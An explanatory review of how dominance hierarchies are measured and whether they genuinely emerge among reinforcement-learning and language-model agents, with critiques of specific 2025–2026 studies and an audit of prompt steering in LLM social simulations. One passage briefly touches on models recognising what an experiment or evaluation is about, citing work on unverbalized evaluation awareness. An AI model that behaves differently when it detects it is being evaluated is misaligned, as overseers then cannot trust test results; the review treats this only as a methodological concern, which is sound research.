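A perfect order among three agents is almost no evidence of a real hierarchy, but a perfect order among ten would be very hard to explain by chance. A fixed cut-off for $h$ ignores this effect of group size. *socialh*, which describes software for ranking farm animals, gives a common rule that an $h$ above 0.9 indicates a strongly linear hierarchy. *Phenotypic variability between Social Dominance Ranks in laboratory mice* uses a cut-off of 0.70. If a coin toss decided the winner in each pair, a group of four would pass either cut-off 37.5% of the time. A group of six would pass the 0.70 cut-off 12% of the time, according to Landau's full list of outcomes.

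Small groups can still provide good evidence if there are enough of them. The chance that five separate groups of four would all form perfect orders by coin toss is less than 1%. Researchers can also use a measure whose chance value doesn't depend on group size. In *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, Shizuka and McDonald (2012) propose measuring the share of triads that have no cycle, counting only triads in which all three pairs have met. By coin toss, three-quarters of these triads would have no cycle on average.

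Whether a hierarchy is steeper than expected by chance depends on the null model the researcher chooses. *Social dominance and cooperation in female vampire bats* reverses the direction of individual conflicts at random, 5,000 times, and recalculates each measure. De Vries and colleagues instead treat every possible division of a pair's disputes as equally likely, so 10–0 is as probable as 5–5. For six agents with ten disputes per pair, the average steepness expected by chance is about 0.19 under the first method and 0.37 under the second. An observed steepness of 0.3 would therefore be above the chance average under the first method but below it under the second. The first method tests whether the results are lopsided at all, while the second already allows for lopsided pairs and tests whether the same members keep winning across pairs.

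The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality in wealth or anything else that agents can hold, also depends on group size. If $x_i$ is what agent $i$ has and $\bar{x}$ is the average,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

When one agent has everything, the Gini coefficient is $(n-1)/n$ rather than 1. A Gini of 0.60 is therefore 90% of the maximum for three agents but only 61% for a hundred. Dividing by $(n-1)/n$ corrects for group size. Chance also produces some inequality. If an experimenter gives 60 coins one at a time to randomly chosen members of a group of six, the Gini will average about 0.15. A perfect pecking order isn't particularly unequal by this measure. In a group of six, the members dominate 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, which gives a Gini of 0.39. *Social hierarchy position in female mice is associated with plasma corticosterone levels* reports the Gini of wins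 and losses alongside $h'$, steepness and three other measures.

Landau found that differences in ability, such as strength or cleverness, would usually produce a near-perfect hierarchy only if tiny differences were decisive. If abilities are evenly spread and the chance of dominating rises in proportion to the gap in ability, the expected $h$ for six members is only 0.57, compared with 0.43 if coin tosses decide who dominates. Landau therefore suspected that social factors, such as earlier wins, helped produce the hierarchies observed in hens. Earlier wins also produced a ranking among the agents in Puga-Gonzalez and colleagues' simulation, and in *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors* they did so even among equally strong competitors.

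Chase and Lindquist describe an experiment with cichlid fish that separates ability from the effect of the group. Researchers put the same fish together twice, with a two-week break so that they would forget one another. When only two fish met, the same one dominated both times in 94% of pairs. In groups of four, this fell to 75% of pairs, and only 27% of the groups formed the same hierarchy again. By chance alone, the same fish would dominate in half of pairs, and about 4% of groups would repeat their hierarchy. The fishes' own qualities mattered, but a fish's rank in one group was a poor guide to its rank when the group formed again.

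### Chicken Coop

Researchers can restart an experiment with artificial agents hundreds of times. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using small reinforcement-learning agents that had no language. The agents played Chicken, a two-player game in which each player chooses "hawk" (fight) or "dove" (yield). When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 5 and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each.

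In the group version, Chicken Coop, a program randomly pairs up six agents for each round. Each agent sees only its opponent's identity number. Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk against that agent was over 55 percentage points higher than the other agent's rate against it. They trained 300 populations separately, all with the same learning method.

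The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained cycles. Assuming that each of those 17 appeared in one population, probably around 283 populations formed a perfect order. If coin tosses had decided each pair, only about 7 populations would have done so.

The populations reliably formed a ranking, but which agent came first was arbitrary. Six agents can form 720 perfect orders. If every population formed one and all were equally likely, 300 populations would produce about 245 different orders, close to the 248 observed. The match is also close when populations with cycles are left out, with 231 orders observed and about 234 expected. No order appeared more than three times, which is also about what equal odds would give.

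A researcher who saw only one of these populations might well conclude that the agent that beat all the others was the most skilled. If the population had started differently, that agent could just as easily have finished last. A researcher could make the same mistake after a single run of a society of language-model agents.

The payoffs explain much of this result. An agent does better to yield to a hawk and lose 2 than to fight it and lose 10, but it does better to fight a dove. So two agents that can recognise each other have only two kinds of stable arrangement: one consistently yields, or both choose at random, each fighting 5 times in 13. If both choose at random, each loses 0.77 per round on average. If one always yields, the pair gains 3 in total, though the one that yields does worse than under random choice. Taking turns would be fairer and give the pair the same total, but these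 agents can't remember who yielded last time.

Dominance within each pair is thus almost built into the game. But the rules do not require the 15 pairs to fit a single order, so that order is a better candidate for an emergent property. It may arise because each agent uses one network against all its opponents, so learning to fight one makes it more likely to fight the rest.

To test whether agents needed to recognise one another, Rachum and colleagues replaced the number identifying an agent's opponent with a random one in some rounds. They varied the share of rounds across 11 levels and trained ten populations at each. The less reliably agents could identify opponents, the more similarly the two members of a pair treated each other. This is good evidence that recognition caused the difference in treatment, because only the agents' information changed. Some inequality could still arise with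 identities hidden. With these payoffs, two agents could always fight while the other four always yielded, and none would gain by switching, which would create two classes rather than a ranking of all six.

Rachum and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy could outlast its members. They moved some trained agents into a new group, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and trained the newcomers. With two trained agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the original group, compared with 50% expected by chance.

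A simpler process than teaching could account for this. A trained agent keeps fighting the identity numbers that used to rank below it and yielding to those that ranked above it, so newcomers learn to be timid or bold depending on the number they hold. On average, half the pairs of newcomers have at least one trained agent ranked between them. If the trained agents determined the order of only those pairs and the order of the rest was random, the match would average 75%.

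Rachum and colleagues found that ties and cycles were least common at the very top and bottom of the ranking, both in groups of 12 artificial agents and in groups of 12 mice. This comparison with animals is weaker because they chose the learning rate that made the agents and mice look most alike. In preliminary tests, agents that learned faster also changed rank from time to time, as animals do.

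### Measuring influence

Later work explains why identity matters. *Position* (2026) analyses agents that do best by choosing different options. If the agents are identical and anonymous, they can only choose at random, and in a large group about 63% of them collide. Identity numbers solve this by letting agents learn fixed roles, as they did in Chicken Coop. But fixed roles stop working when the best arrangement depends on something that no single agent can see. *Theory of Scene* (2026) finds the same collision problem in identical language model agents, which all went for the same target when they acted only on a shared description.

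Other researchers have measured who influences whom, which is closer to network position than to dominance. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to push a box past obstacles. They calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's situation changed slightly, and ranked the agents by how much the others depended on them. The leader often changed when the task moved from pushing straight ahead to turning. Depending on the random starting settings, either one agent kept the lead or the lead alternated. Any three unequal totals can be ranked, so the existence of a ranking is not informative here. The changes of leader are more interesting because they show that influence depended on the task.

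Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, used a measure called trophic incoherence, which comes from the study of food webs. It assigns each agent a level, $\ell_i$, choosing the levels so that links of influence run as nearly as possible from one level to the next. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from $i$ to $j$, the incoherence is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(\ell_j-\ell_i-1)^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}$$

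Incoherence is 0 for a chain of command in which each agent deals only with the next, and 1 for a three-agent cycle. A perfect pecking order among six agents, with $h$ = 1, scores 0.22 because its top member also has direct links to agents far below it. Low incoherence and high linearity are therefore different findings, though researchers may describe both as a strong hierarchy.

In Mao and Tino's simulation, agents searched for food in groups of three, and one member of each group acted as its speaker. Stable hierarchies appeared only when mutation kept creating large enough differences in inherited ability. Differences in the starting population mattered mainly at the beginning. But the rules gave more capable agents a better chance of becoming speaker, a larger share of the food and an advantage in reproduction, so some concentration of influence was to be expected. The simulation is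 better evidence about what keeps a hierarchy going than about whether agents would create one without these advantages.

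## Do hierarchies arise among language-model agents, or are they built in?

Language-model agents defer less to their partners when their instructions call them senior, and more when the instructions call them junior. There is much less evidence that they form hierarchies by themselves. Several studies from 2026 report status, authority or elites among agents, but the researchers either supplied part of the ranking or measured something other than who outranks whom.

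### Four tests of an emergent hierarchy

Four tests help to decide whether a reported hierarchy is emergent:

- The instructions and rules do not contain the rank. An agent that yields because its prompt calls it a trainee is just doing as it was told.
- The hierarchy is stronger than a null model would produce. In a small group, chance alone often gives a perfect pecking order.
- It survives a shuffle of names and speaking order. If whichever agent speaks first always comes top, the rank belongs to the turn and not to the agent.
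- It affects what the agents do later. A ranking calculated from the first half of a run should help to predict who yields to whom in the second half.

The agents in Chicken Coop, which used no language, do fairly well on these tests. They formed a single pecking order far more often than chance predicts, although the rules did not require one. Any agent could end up on top, and the order partly survived a change of members. No study of language-model agents discussed below has shown as much.

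### Senior and junior labels

In a 1972 experiment by Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch, pairs of US Air Force personnel judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each person believed that their partner held a different military rank. After seeing their partner's answer, they could change their own. People who thought their partner outranked them deferred more often, even though rank was irrelevant to the task.

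*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted this design for pairs of language models. Both models rated how positive a film review was, from 0 to 1. Each then read a description of its partner, saw the partner's rating and could revise its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Each of the six conditions had about 500 trials, and every trial used fresh copies of the models. The stronger model was GPT-4.1-nano and the weaker one was GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models have long since replaced both. Pairs of identical models were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano.

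| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Identical | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Stronger, weaker | Senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| Stronger, weaker | Junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Stronger, weaker | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Stronger, weaker | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The labels clearly caused the difference between the identical models, because it almost vanished when the labels were equal. But the instructions specified the rank and also stated whose judgement should take precedence. An earlier version of the experiment described only the partners' credentials and expertise, as studies of people do. The gap in that version was 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Barkett concludes that these models respond much more to explicit instructions about roles than to the indirect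 signals from which people infer status.

Even the response to the labels might not involve status. Barkett's senior partner was presented as an expert in judging reviews, and it is sensible to give an expert's opinion more weight regardless of rank. Berger and colleagues, by contrast, used a rank that was irrelevant to the task.

Barkett also concludes that real differences in capability override the labels. The table offers little support for this. When the stronger and weaker models had equal labels, they deferred at nearly the same rate, so the difference in capability produced no ranking. The senior label also cut the stronger model's deference rate from 75.7% to 37.1%. The weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, hardly responded to any label, but it may respond little to such descriptions whatever its partner's capability. An experimenter could check this by giving the two labels to two copies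 of it, which none of the six conditions did.

Both models deferred much more often in mixed pairs than in identical ones. Barkett suggests that they had some implicit sense of their relative capability, but they did not know which model their partner was and saw only one number from it. A simpler explanation is that a model can't move towards a partner that already agrees with it. Two copies of the same model will often give the same rating, and every such trial counts as one without deference. Two different models probably disagree more often, so they have more chances to defer. Comparing only the trials in which the ratings differed would show how much of the increase remains.

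Because each trial ended after a single revision, the experiment can't show whether a rank would have lasted.

### Authority in a village of two clans

The Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described rural society as circles of obligation around each person, strong among close kin and weaker further out. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would develop such an order, including figures of authority, without being told to.

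Ji and colleagues' village had 18 agents, most often running on DeepSeek-V3. Twelve belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. Every agent rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5. In each of 30 rounds, a program sorted the agents into communities based on these ratings. The members of a community discussed how to divide their labour among three goods, and could propose a plan for up to three others at a time. There was no vote and no agent could enforce a plan, so each agent then made its own decision. The community pooled what its members produced and shared it out according to their preferences. The researchers ran the village five times with all agents equally skilled, and five times with each group skilled at a different good.

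The researchers scored an agent's authority from 0 to 1 by how closely other agents' final decisions matched its proposals to them. Trust, family membership and accumulated benefits explained only about 10% of the variation in authority. Adding the number of proposals an agent made raised this to about 69%. The researchers conclude that agents gained authority by setting the agenda, and compare these agents to the "big men" of Melanesia, who lead through their ability to organise others rather than through an inherited position.

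Part of this result is true by definition. An agent that makes no proposals has an authority of 0, so the number of proposals must predict authority to some extent. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that half the agents make no proposals in a given round, and the rest make one, two or three, equally often. Those who make proposals have an average authority of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many they make. Proposals after the first therefore don't raise an agent's average authority, yet the number of proposals explains 67% of the variation in authority. How much of the real 69% arises this way depends on how many agents made no proposals. Repeating the analysis with only the agents that made at least one would show how much.

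The researchers' reading has some support, though. Their score measures how well proposals match decisions, so an agent whose many proposals are all ignored should still score low. They left out agents' plans for themselves to isolate influence over others. Once they accounted for proposals, the complexity of an agent's speeches had no clear link with authority, so elaborate talk was evidently not enough. They caution that the jump in explained variance does not identify a cause.

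A close match between a proposal and what its recipient does may not be a sign of influence. If A advises a skilled farmer to farm, A's measured authority rises even if the farmer would have farmed anyway. The agents quickly settled into a steady division of labour, so their choices were probably easy to guess. A suitable null model would compare each proposal with what its recipient did in the previous round, or rerun the decision without the proposal.

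Ji and colleagues also removed the parts of the program that made agents appraise one another's actions, judge them morally and update their trust. Average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3. But the share of proposals that agents addressed to others also fell, from 44% to 14%, and fewer proposals mean less authority by definition. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is more informative, because authority fell by 39% while the number of proposals fell by only 13%. The figures for GPT-4o-mini provide no further evidence, because they match those for DeepSeek-V3 to the last digit on every measure in the comparison. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one set is probably an error.

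The results are weakest on whether agents kept their authority. Authority remained unequally distributed throughout the 30 rounds, which Ji and colleagues describe as persistent stratification. But authority can stay unequal while the agents who hold it change, and an agent's past authority did not significantly predict its later authority in any of their four analyses. These analyses give no sign of a stable ranking, though they used 540 observations, the number that a single run of 18 agents over 30 rounds provides, so they could have missed a modest effect.

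The division between families is different because the researchers created it and the agents' behaviour only maintained it. When all agents had the same skills, 34.2% of proposals were within families and 6.9% went from one family to the other. If agents had chosen recipients at random, proposals between families would have been slightly more common, since there are 72 possible sender-recipient pairs between families and only 60 within them. The difference is far too large to be chance, but relatives trusted each other more from the start, and trust determined which agents met in the same community.

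One family also did better than the other. When skills were identical, members of the first family accumulated an average benefit of 51.0, compared with 42.4 in the second family and 42.9 among agents without a family. The first family's lead was similar when skills differed. If the difference is real, it could be the most interesting hierarchy in the study, because nothing in the families' descriptions favours either one. But agents speak in turn and can read what others have said, so a family may gain from being early in the list. The agents' preferences were also drawn at random and may have happened to suit the first family. Swapping the families' names and places in the order would distinguish between these explanations.

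### Elites that do most of the work

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied much larger groups, of 8 to 512 agents. All agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B. The groups worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering problems, and the researchers recorded about 1.5 million coordination steps.

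The basic unit in these records is a claim, such as a proposed solution, a criticism or an intermediate result. Agents can revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or hand part of the work to another agent. The researchers traced these actions back to the original claims to see how much activity each one set off and which agents contributed. They then measured how unequally the agents shared the effort.

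| Agents | Gini coefficient of effort | Share of the busiest 10% | Effective number of agents, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% | 88% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 21% | 81% |
| 128 | 0.31 | 23% | 73% |
| 512 | 0.39 | 29% | 64% |

The effective number of agents is how many equally busy agents would give the same concentration of effort. For the largest group, which had 512 agents, it is about 328. The busiest tenth did almost three times their equal share of the work, but most of it was still spread over hundreds of agents.

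Little of the rise comes from the Gini coefficient's dependence on group size. Dividing each coefficient by its largest possible value changes 0.20 to 0.23 for 8 agents and leaves 0.39 unchanged for 512. Chance could explain more of the rise. Venkatesh and Cui compare the agents' shares with an equal split, but random contributions would also be unequal, especially when there are few per agent. They would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.20 for 8 agents averaging six contributions each, and about 0.39 for 512 agents averaging two each.

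So a fall from six contributions per agent to two would be enough to produce the whole increase. The researchers enlarged the tasks along with the groups to keep the demand for coordination balanced, which should limit any such fall. Even so, a better baseline would randomly assign the actual number of contributions in each group to its agents.

Some of the concentration may also come from the communication channels the researchers gave the agents. In the star layout, messages passed through a central agent, and other layouts were trees or explicit hierarchies. An average over all layouts therefore includes some inequality that the experimenters built in. The fully connected groups are a fairer test of whether hierarchies arise on their own, though even there the speaking order might decide whose claim gets attention first.

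Doing most of the work is also weak evidence of power. In an office, a junior employee may write most of the documents, while the manager who assigns the work and approves the result writes very little. An agent could likewise make a hundred revisions because others keep contradicting it, without being in charge.

The records could support a more direct test, since they show who handed work to whom and whose claims others contradicted. A researcher could enter these interactions in a table like the win-loss matrix for animals and check whether the same agents kept giving out work and winning arguments on later tasks, so that no agent would rank highly just for being active.

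Venkatesh and Cui connect elites with performance. Of the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed, and the failed runs had more contradiction and less merging of claims. A rule that made agents combine their lines of reasoning when disagreements piled up improved success by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and layout. It also reduced the busiest agents' share of the effort. But the rule changed both how agents combined their work and who did the work, so the improvement doesn't show that elites caused the failures.

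### Cumulative advantage

The explanation that Venkatesh and Cui offer for their elites is cumulative advantage, the process by which early success attracts further success. They model the chance that an agent will next work on claim $i$ as

$$P(i) = \frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

where $x_i$ is the activity that the claim has already attracted. If $\beta$ is 0, past activity makes no difference and all claims are equally likely. If $\beta$ is 1, a claim with twice the activity is twice as likely to attract the next contribution.

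Suppose two equally good songs start with one recommendation each, and 98 listeners arrive in turn, each recommending one of the songs. If listeners ignore the counts and choose at random, each song will finish with between 40 and 60 recommendations about 97% of the time. If they choose with probability proportional to the current counts ($\beta = 1$), every result from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. About half the time, one song will have at least three times as many recommendations as the other, purely because of luck among the first few listeners.

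Venkatesh and Cui found that claims with more past activity were more likely to attract further work, and that this effect grew with group size. Effort was also more concentrated in the conditions where the effect was strongest. However, a good claim will attract work both early and late on its merits. To separate merit from the influence of past activity, a researcher has to know how popular each claim would have been if nobody had seen what others chose.

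In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets. Agents took part one at a time. Each saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one.

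Every model population had one "world" of 1,440 agents that could not see one another's choices, which gave the baseline appeal of each song. There were also 16 worlds of 720 agents that could see how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight of these listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

Seeing the counts made the songs' popularity more unequal in 12 of the 13 populations when the order was random, and in all 13 when popular songs came first. The choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' baseline appeal did, again in 12 of the 13 populations when the order was random and in all 13 when popular songs came first.

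Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with the original human data. Inequality rose most among models without a reasoning mode, less among people, and least among reasoning models. In the second half of the experiment, choices moved closer to the songs' baseline appeal in 15 of the 16 human markets, but not consistently in the AI populations. The comparison is rough because people listened to different songs and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents only read lyrics.

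This is the only one of the four studies whose ranking meets all four tests. No instruction named a winning song, a world without social influence served as the null model, the effect persisted when the titles were randomly ordered, and early popularity shaped later choices. But the study ranked songs rather than agents. Each agent acted only once, so none could gain or lose status, and none had to defer to another.

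The same design could test for a hierarchy among agents if they chose among advisers and saw how often others had consulted each one. In one set of worlds, the advisers would be copies of the same model, so none would deserve more clients than another. If some advisers still attracted most of the clients, and clients followed their advice even when it was wrong, the agents would have formed a status hierarchy that the experimenters had not assigned.

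### Inequality from scarcity alone

Agents don't need to influence one another's opinions to become unequal. Suppose ten agents compete for identical meals, and each can eat at most one per round. If there are $k$ meals for $n$ agents, the Gini coefficient for that round is

$$G = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

Inequality is 0.2 with eight meals and 0.6 with four, whether the agents fight, negotiate or draw lots. As long as every meal is eaten, the scarcity of food completely determines the inequality, so an experimenter who makes food scarcer will see "more hierarchy" whatever the agents are like.

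Over a longer period, inequality also depends on whether the same agents keep winning. If chance decides who gets the four meals each round, the totals even out, and the Gini coefficient falls to about 0.07 after 100 rounds. But if eating makes an agent stronger and the strongest agents always eat first, the four that happened to eat in the first round will eat in every round, and the coefficient will stay at 0.6. With eight meals, it would stay at 0.2 because food is less scarce.

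These agents have no memory of one another, no theory of mind and no language, yet they end up with a permanent upper class. The earlier simulations, in which animals that win become more likely to win again, produce full rankings with rules that are barely more complex. A high Gini coefficient in a society of language-model agents is therefore poor evidence of social intelligence until researchers have run the same environment with much simpler agents. If agents that follow one fixed rule become just as unequal with the same food supply, the environment is enough to explain the result. If the language-model agents are more unequal than the simple ones, or share scarce food more evenly, researchers need to explain the difference by how the agents behave.

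## Is the behaviour the agents' own, or a product of the instructions?

A comparison with simpler agents doesn't show which behaviours language-model agents got from their instructions or training text. If researchers tell agents to distrust anything that contradicts their opinions and then report that stubborn factions emerged, they have mostly measured how well the agents follow instructions. A model may also recognise a famous experiment from its description and reproduce the published result without being asked.

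An experiment can include instructions without being flawed. A game needs rules, and an experimenter may vary an instruction on purpose to measure its effect, as Hansen and colleagues did when they gave agents either a selfish or a shared goal. But it is a mistake for researchers to report the effect of an instruction as something the agents came up with.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on how common these problems are. Its September 2026 version audits 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six requirements, and the table shows how many studies met each one, leaving out those that reported too little to judge. "Strategic games" are studies with explicit payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They include social deduction games such as Werewolf, in which some players hide their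 roles and the others try to identify them.

| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Strategic games | Social deduction games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% | 80.2% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher made up | 92.6% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents retain information between rounds | 83.5% | 86.8% | 100% |
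| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the result | 46.7% | 45.7% | 13.3% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% | 17.3% | 6.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with evidence from people | 36.1% | 32.3% | 22.2% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six requirements, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The failure rates for each requirement are more useful than the 91.1% figure, which sounds worse than it is because each study has six chances to fail. If every study had a 70% chance of meeting each requirement independently, 88% would still break at least one. A study can also fail the realism requirement just because it has no human comparison, which isn't a flaw if it makes no claim about people.

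To test unawareness, the audit team gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The team then told each model to forget the instructions, work out whether they came from a known social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. The models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases overall, 84.2% for strategic games and 91.1% for social deduction games. A study failed if at least three models recognised it. The team could test the prompts from about 15 of the 18 social deduction studies, and only one of those studies passed.

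This test can overstate recognition. The question strongly implies that the model has been shown an experiment, and a model that can name the experiment when asked may never have thought of it while playing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises the same objection to asking models whether they are being evaluated. The models questioned were also often not the ones that had taken part. A 2026 model might recognise a 2023 study because its training text included the paper, which the original agents could not have seen.

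The audit team also report that recognition rose from 50.8% in their pilot review, which used older models, and they conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers chosen by a different search, so the difference in papers may explain some of the rise.

It is hard to see how a study of social deduction games could pass, because a player has to know the rules of Werewolf to play it. But knowing the rules doesn't settle who will win. Recognition matters more in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, so a model that recognises the game can copy this well-known result. None of the ultimatum and similar bargaining studies that the team could test passed.

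The same six models judged whether each study's instructions steered agents towards the behaviour it reported. On average they flagged 50.6% of the instructions, and 78.9% of those for social deduction games. But the models applied very different standards, with GPT-5.6 Terra flagging 72% of all instructions and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The team also compared the models with a human verdict on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.61.

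The models and the human judges disagreed partly because the models tended to treat personality descriptions as steering, whereas the judges accepted them as a way to make agents differ. The models' figure may therefore be somewhat too high. Incomplete reporting could instead make it too low, because when a study publishes only part of its prompt, the steering may be in the unpublished part.

According to the audit's summary, the flagged prompts imposed constraints that "pre-determined the outcome", but the audit didn't test this. Its judges only decided whether a prompt contained any steering. Finding out whether a sentence produced the result requires removing it and rerunning the experiment.

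### Five experiments, run again

The audit team did this for five published experiments, all on older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B.

The clearest case is a simulation of fake news in which thirty agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds, after the researchers had planted it with two of them. The original instructions explained that people often show confirmation bias and told the agent to "demonstrate a similar tendency". At the end, 56.1% of agents believed the story with that passage included, compared with 32.8% without it. The uncertainty range for this 23-point difference is 11.5 to 35.1 points, and a difference of 16 points remained when the team reworded the prompts. Since the passage was all that changed, it must have caused the difference. But a third of the agents still believed the story without it, so the instruction accounts for only part of the spread.

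The passage visibly changed the agents' reasoning. When they were given it, they repeated it and then endorsed the story. Without it, they often asked for independent verification. In nearly every run without the passage that tested a false claim about hurricanes at the equator, all the agents disbelieved the claim within five rounds.

The team made a similarly small change to a game of telephone, in which 15 agents pass on a message in turn. The original instructions asked each agent to relay it "as accurately as possible". When the team removed those words, the message drifted from its original meaning faster. The team also reports no significant difference between chains with these neutral instructions and chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible. This doesn't show that the two were alike, because the estimated difference was larger than the one between the original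 and neutral instructions (0.044 against 0.011) but much less certain.

The largest drop came in an experiment on friendship, and it is harder to interpret. According to balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946, people are uncomfortable when two of their friends are enemies, and tend to change sides until the tension is gone. In this experiment, a group of three counted as balanced if all were friends, if two friends shared an enemy, or if all were enemies. In the original design, each agent received a prompt describing who liked whom and had to state whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. The groups ended up balanced 60.7% of the time, compared with 34.4% in the audit team's version.

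Agents often named Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is good evidence that recognising the theory played a part in the original result. This is much better evidence than asking a model afterwards what the experiment was. But the new version also differed in many other ways. Agents now had personalities, talked in a group, and had to work out from the conversation who disliked whom. They described their opinions in their own words, and a program classified each description by its tone as "positive" or "negative".

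An agent can't side with its friend against a common enemy if it doesn't know who the enemies are. Balance might therefore have fallen because agents lacked information, even if recognition had no effect. Errors by the scoring program could also have lowered it. When the team tested some of the changes separately, conversation alone made almost no difference, while the change meant to prevent recognition lowered balance by 26 points. But that change also removed the facts about other agents' relationships. A better test would keep those facts and disguise the experiment, for example by describing three companies that choose their suppliers.

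The figures also need a chance baseline, which depends on how one-sided feelings are counted. If every relationship in a group of three agents is mutual and equally likely to be friendly or hostile, five of the eight possible patterns are balanced, or 62.5%, slightly more than the original result. If agents can dislike someone who likes them, and any group where this happens counts as unbalanced, only five of 64 patterns are balanced, or about 8%.

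In the fourth experiment, which tested whether agents follow the herd, an agent originally saw a list of other agents' answers to a question before giving its own. The audit team replaced the list with a conversation in which the other agents argued for a particular answer, and agents switched to the group's answer less often. The odds of switching were 1.54 times higher with the list, which is about the difference between switching 40% and 30% of the time. But the list tests whether agents follow a visible count, while the conversation tests whether they give in to argument. The first question is worth asking because shops and social networks display such counts. Hashemi and colleagues studied it using recommendations that earlier agents had actually made.

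The result that survived concerns popularity in a growing social network. Agents joined one at a time and each chose a few existing members as friends. In the original version, they saw how many friends everyone had. In the new one, 300 agents chatted with every member before choosing and never saw those counts. Both versions produced a few agents with very many friends, and the two distributions had nearly the same shape. But newcomers who don't know who is popular can't be choosing friends for their popularity. They must have been responding to something else, perhaps a friendly manner, so the original explanation of the pattern needs fresh support.

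Four of the five results weakened, though the main figures don't show the behaviour disappearing in any of them. The team chose these papers because each broke the steering rule or the recognition rule, and each compared its agents with people and had released its code. The results therefore can't show what share of published findings would fail.

A comparison with papers that follow the rules would also help, because even harmless changes can alter what agents do. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic player in plain prose, a bulleted list and a table, then had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the format alone moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's by one point. So if a redesign changes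 an outcome, the original result may have come from leading instructions, or the model may just be sensitive to wording. The audit team checked for this by rewording prompts in the fake news and network experiments, but not in the friendship experiment.

### Recognising a game and acting on it

In 2025 there was a direct dispute over whether recognition explains what agents did in the experiment where populations settled on shared conventions. Agents were paired, and each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and then they met new partners. Eventually the whole population used the same letter.

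Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the instructions to 14 models and asked what they resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can distinguish agents that develop a convention from agents that reproduce what they have read about conventions. Disguising the letters wouldn't help, they argue, because models could still recognise the game from its structure. One solution, they say, is to invent a game that appears in no model's training data, but researchers would then have no human results to compare it with.

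In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original experimenters asked the models whether they were playing against one partner or a population. Every model answered that it had one partner. With one partner, it makes sense to stick to the first letter that works, but in a population this would delay agreement because different pairs would stick to different letters. The models therefore misidentified the game, and rigidly following the textbook strategy for one partner would not have produced the result.

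The other evidence is stronger. A small group of agents that always chose a different letter could overturn an established convention. Even without such a group, populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes dropped a convention for one the model was biased towards. Neither result would be expected from agents reciting the game's known ending.

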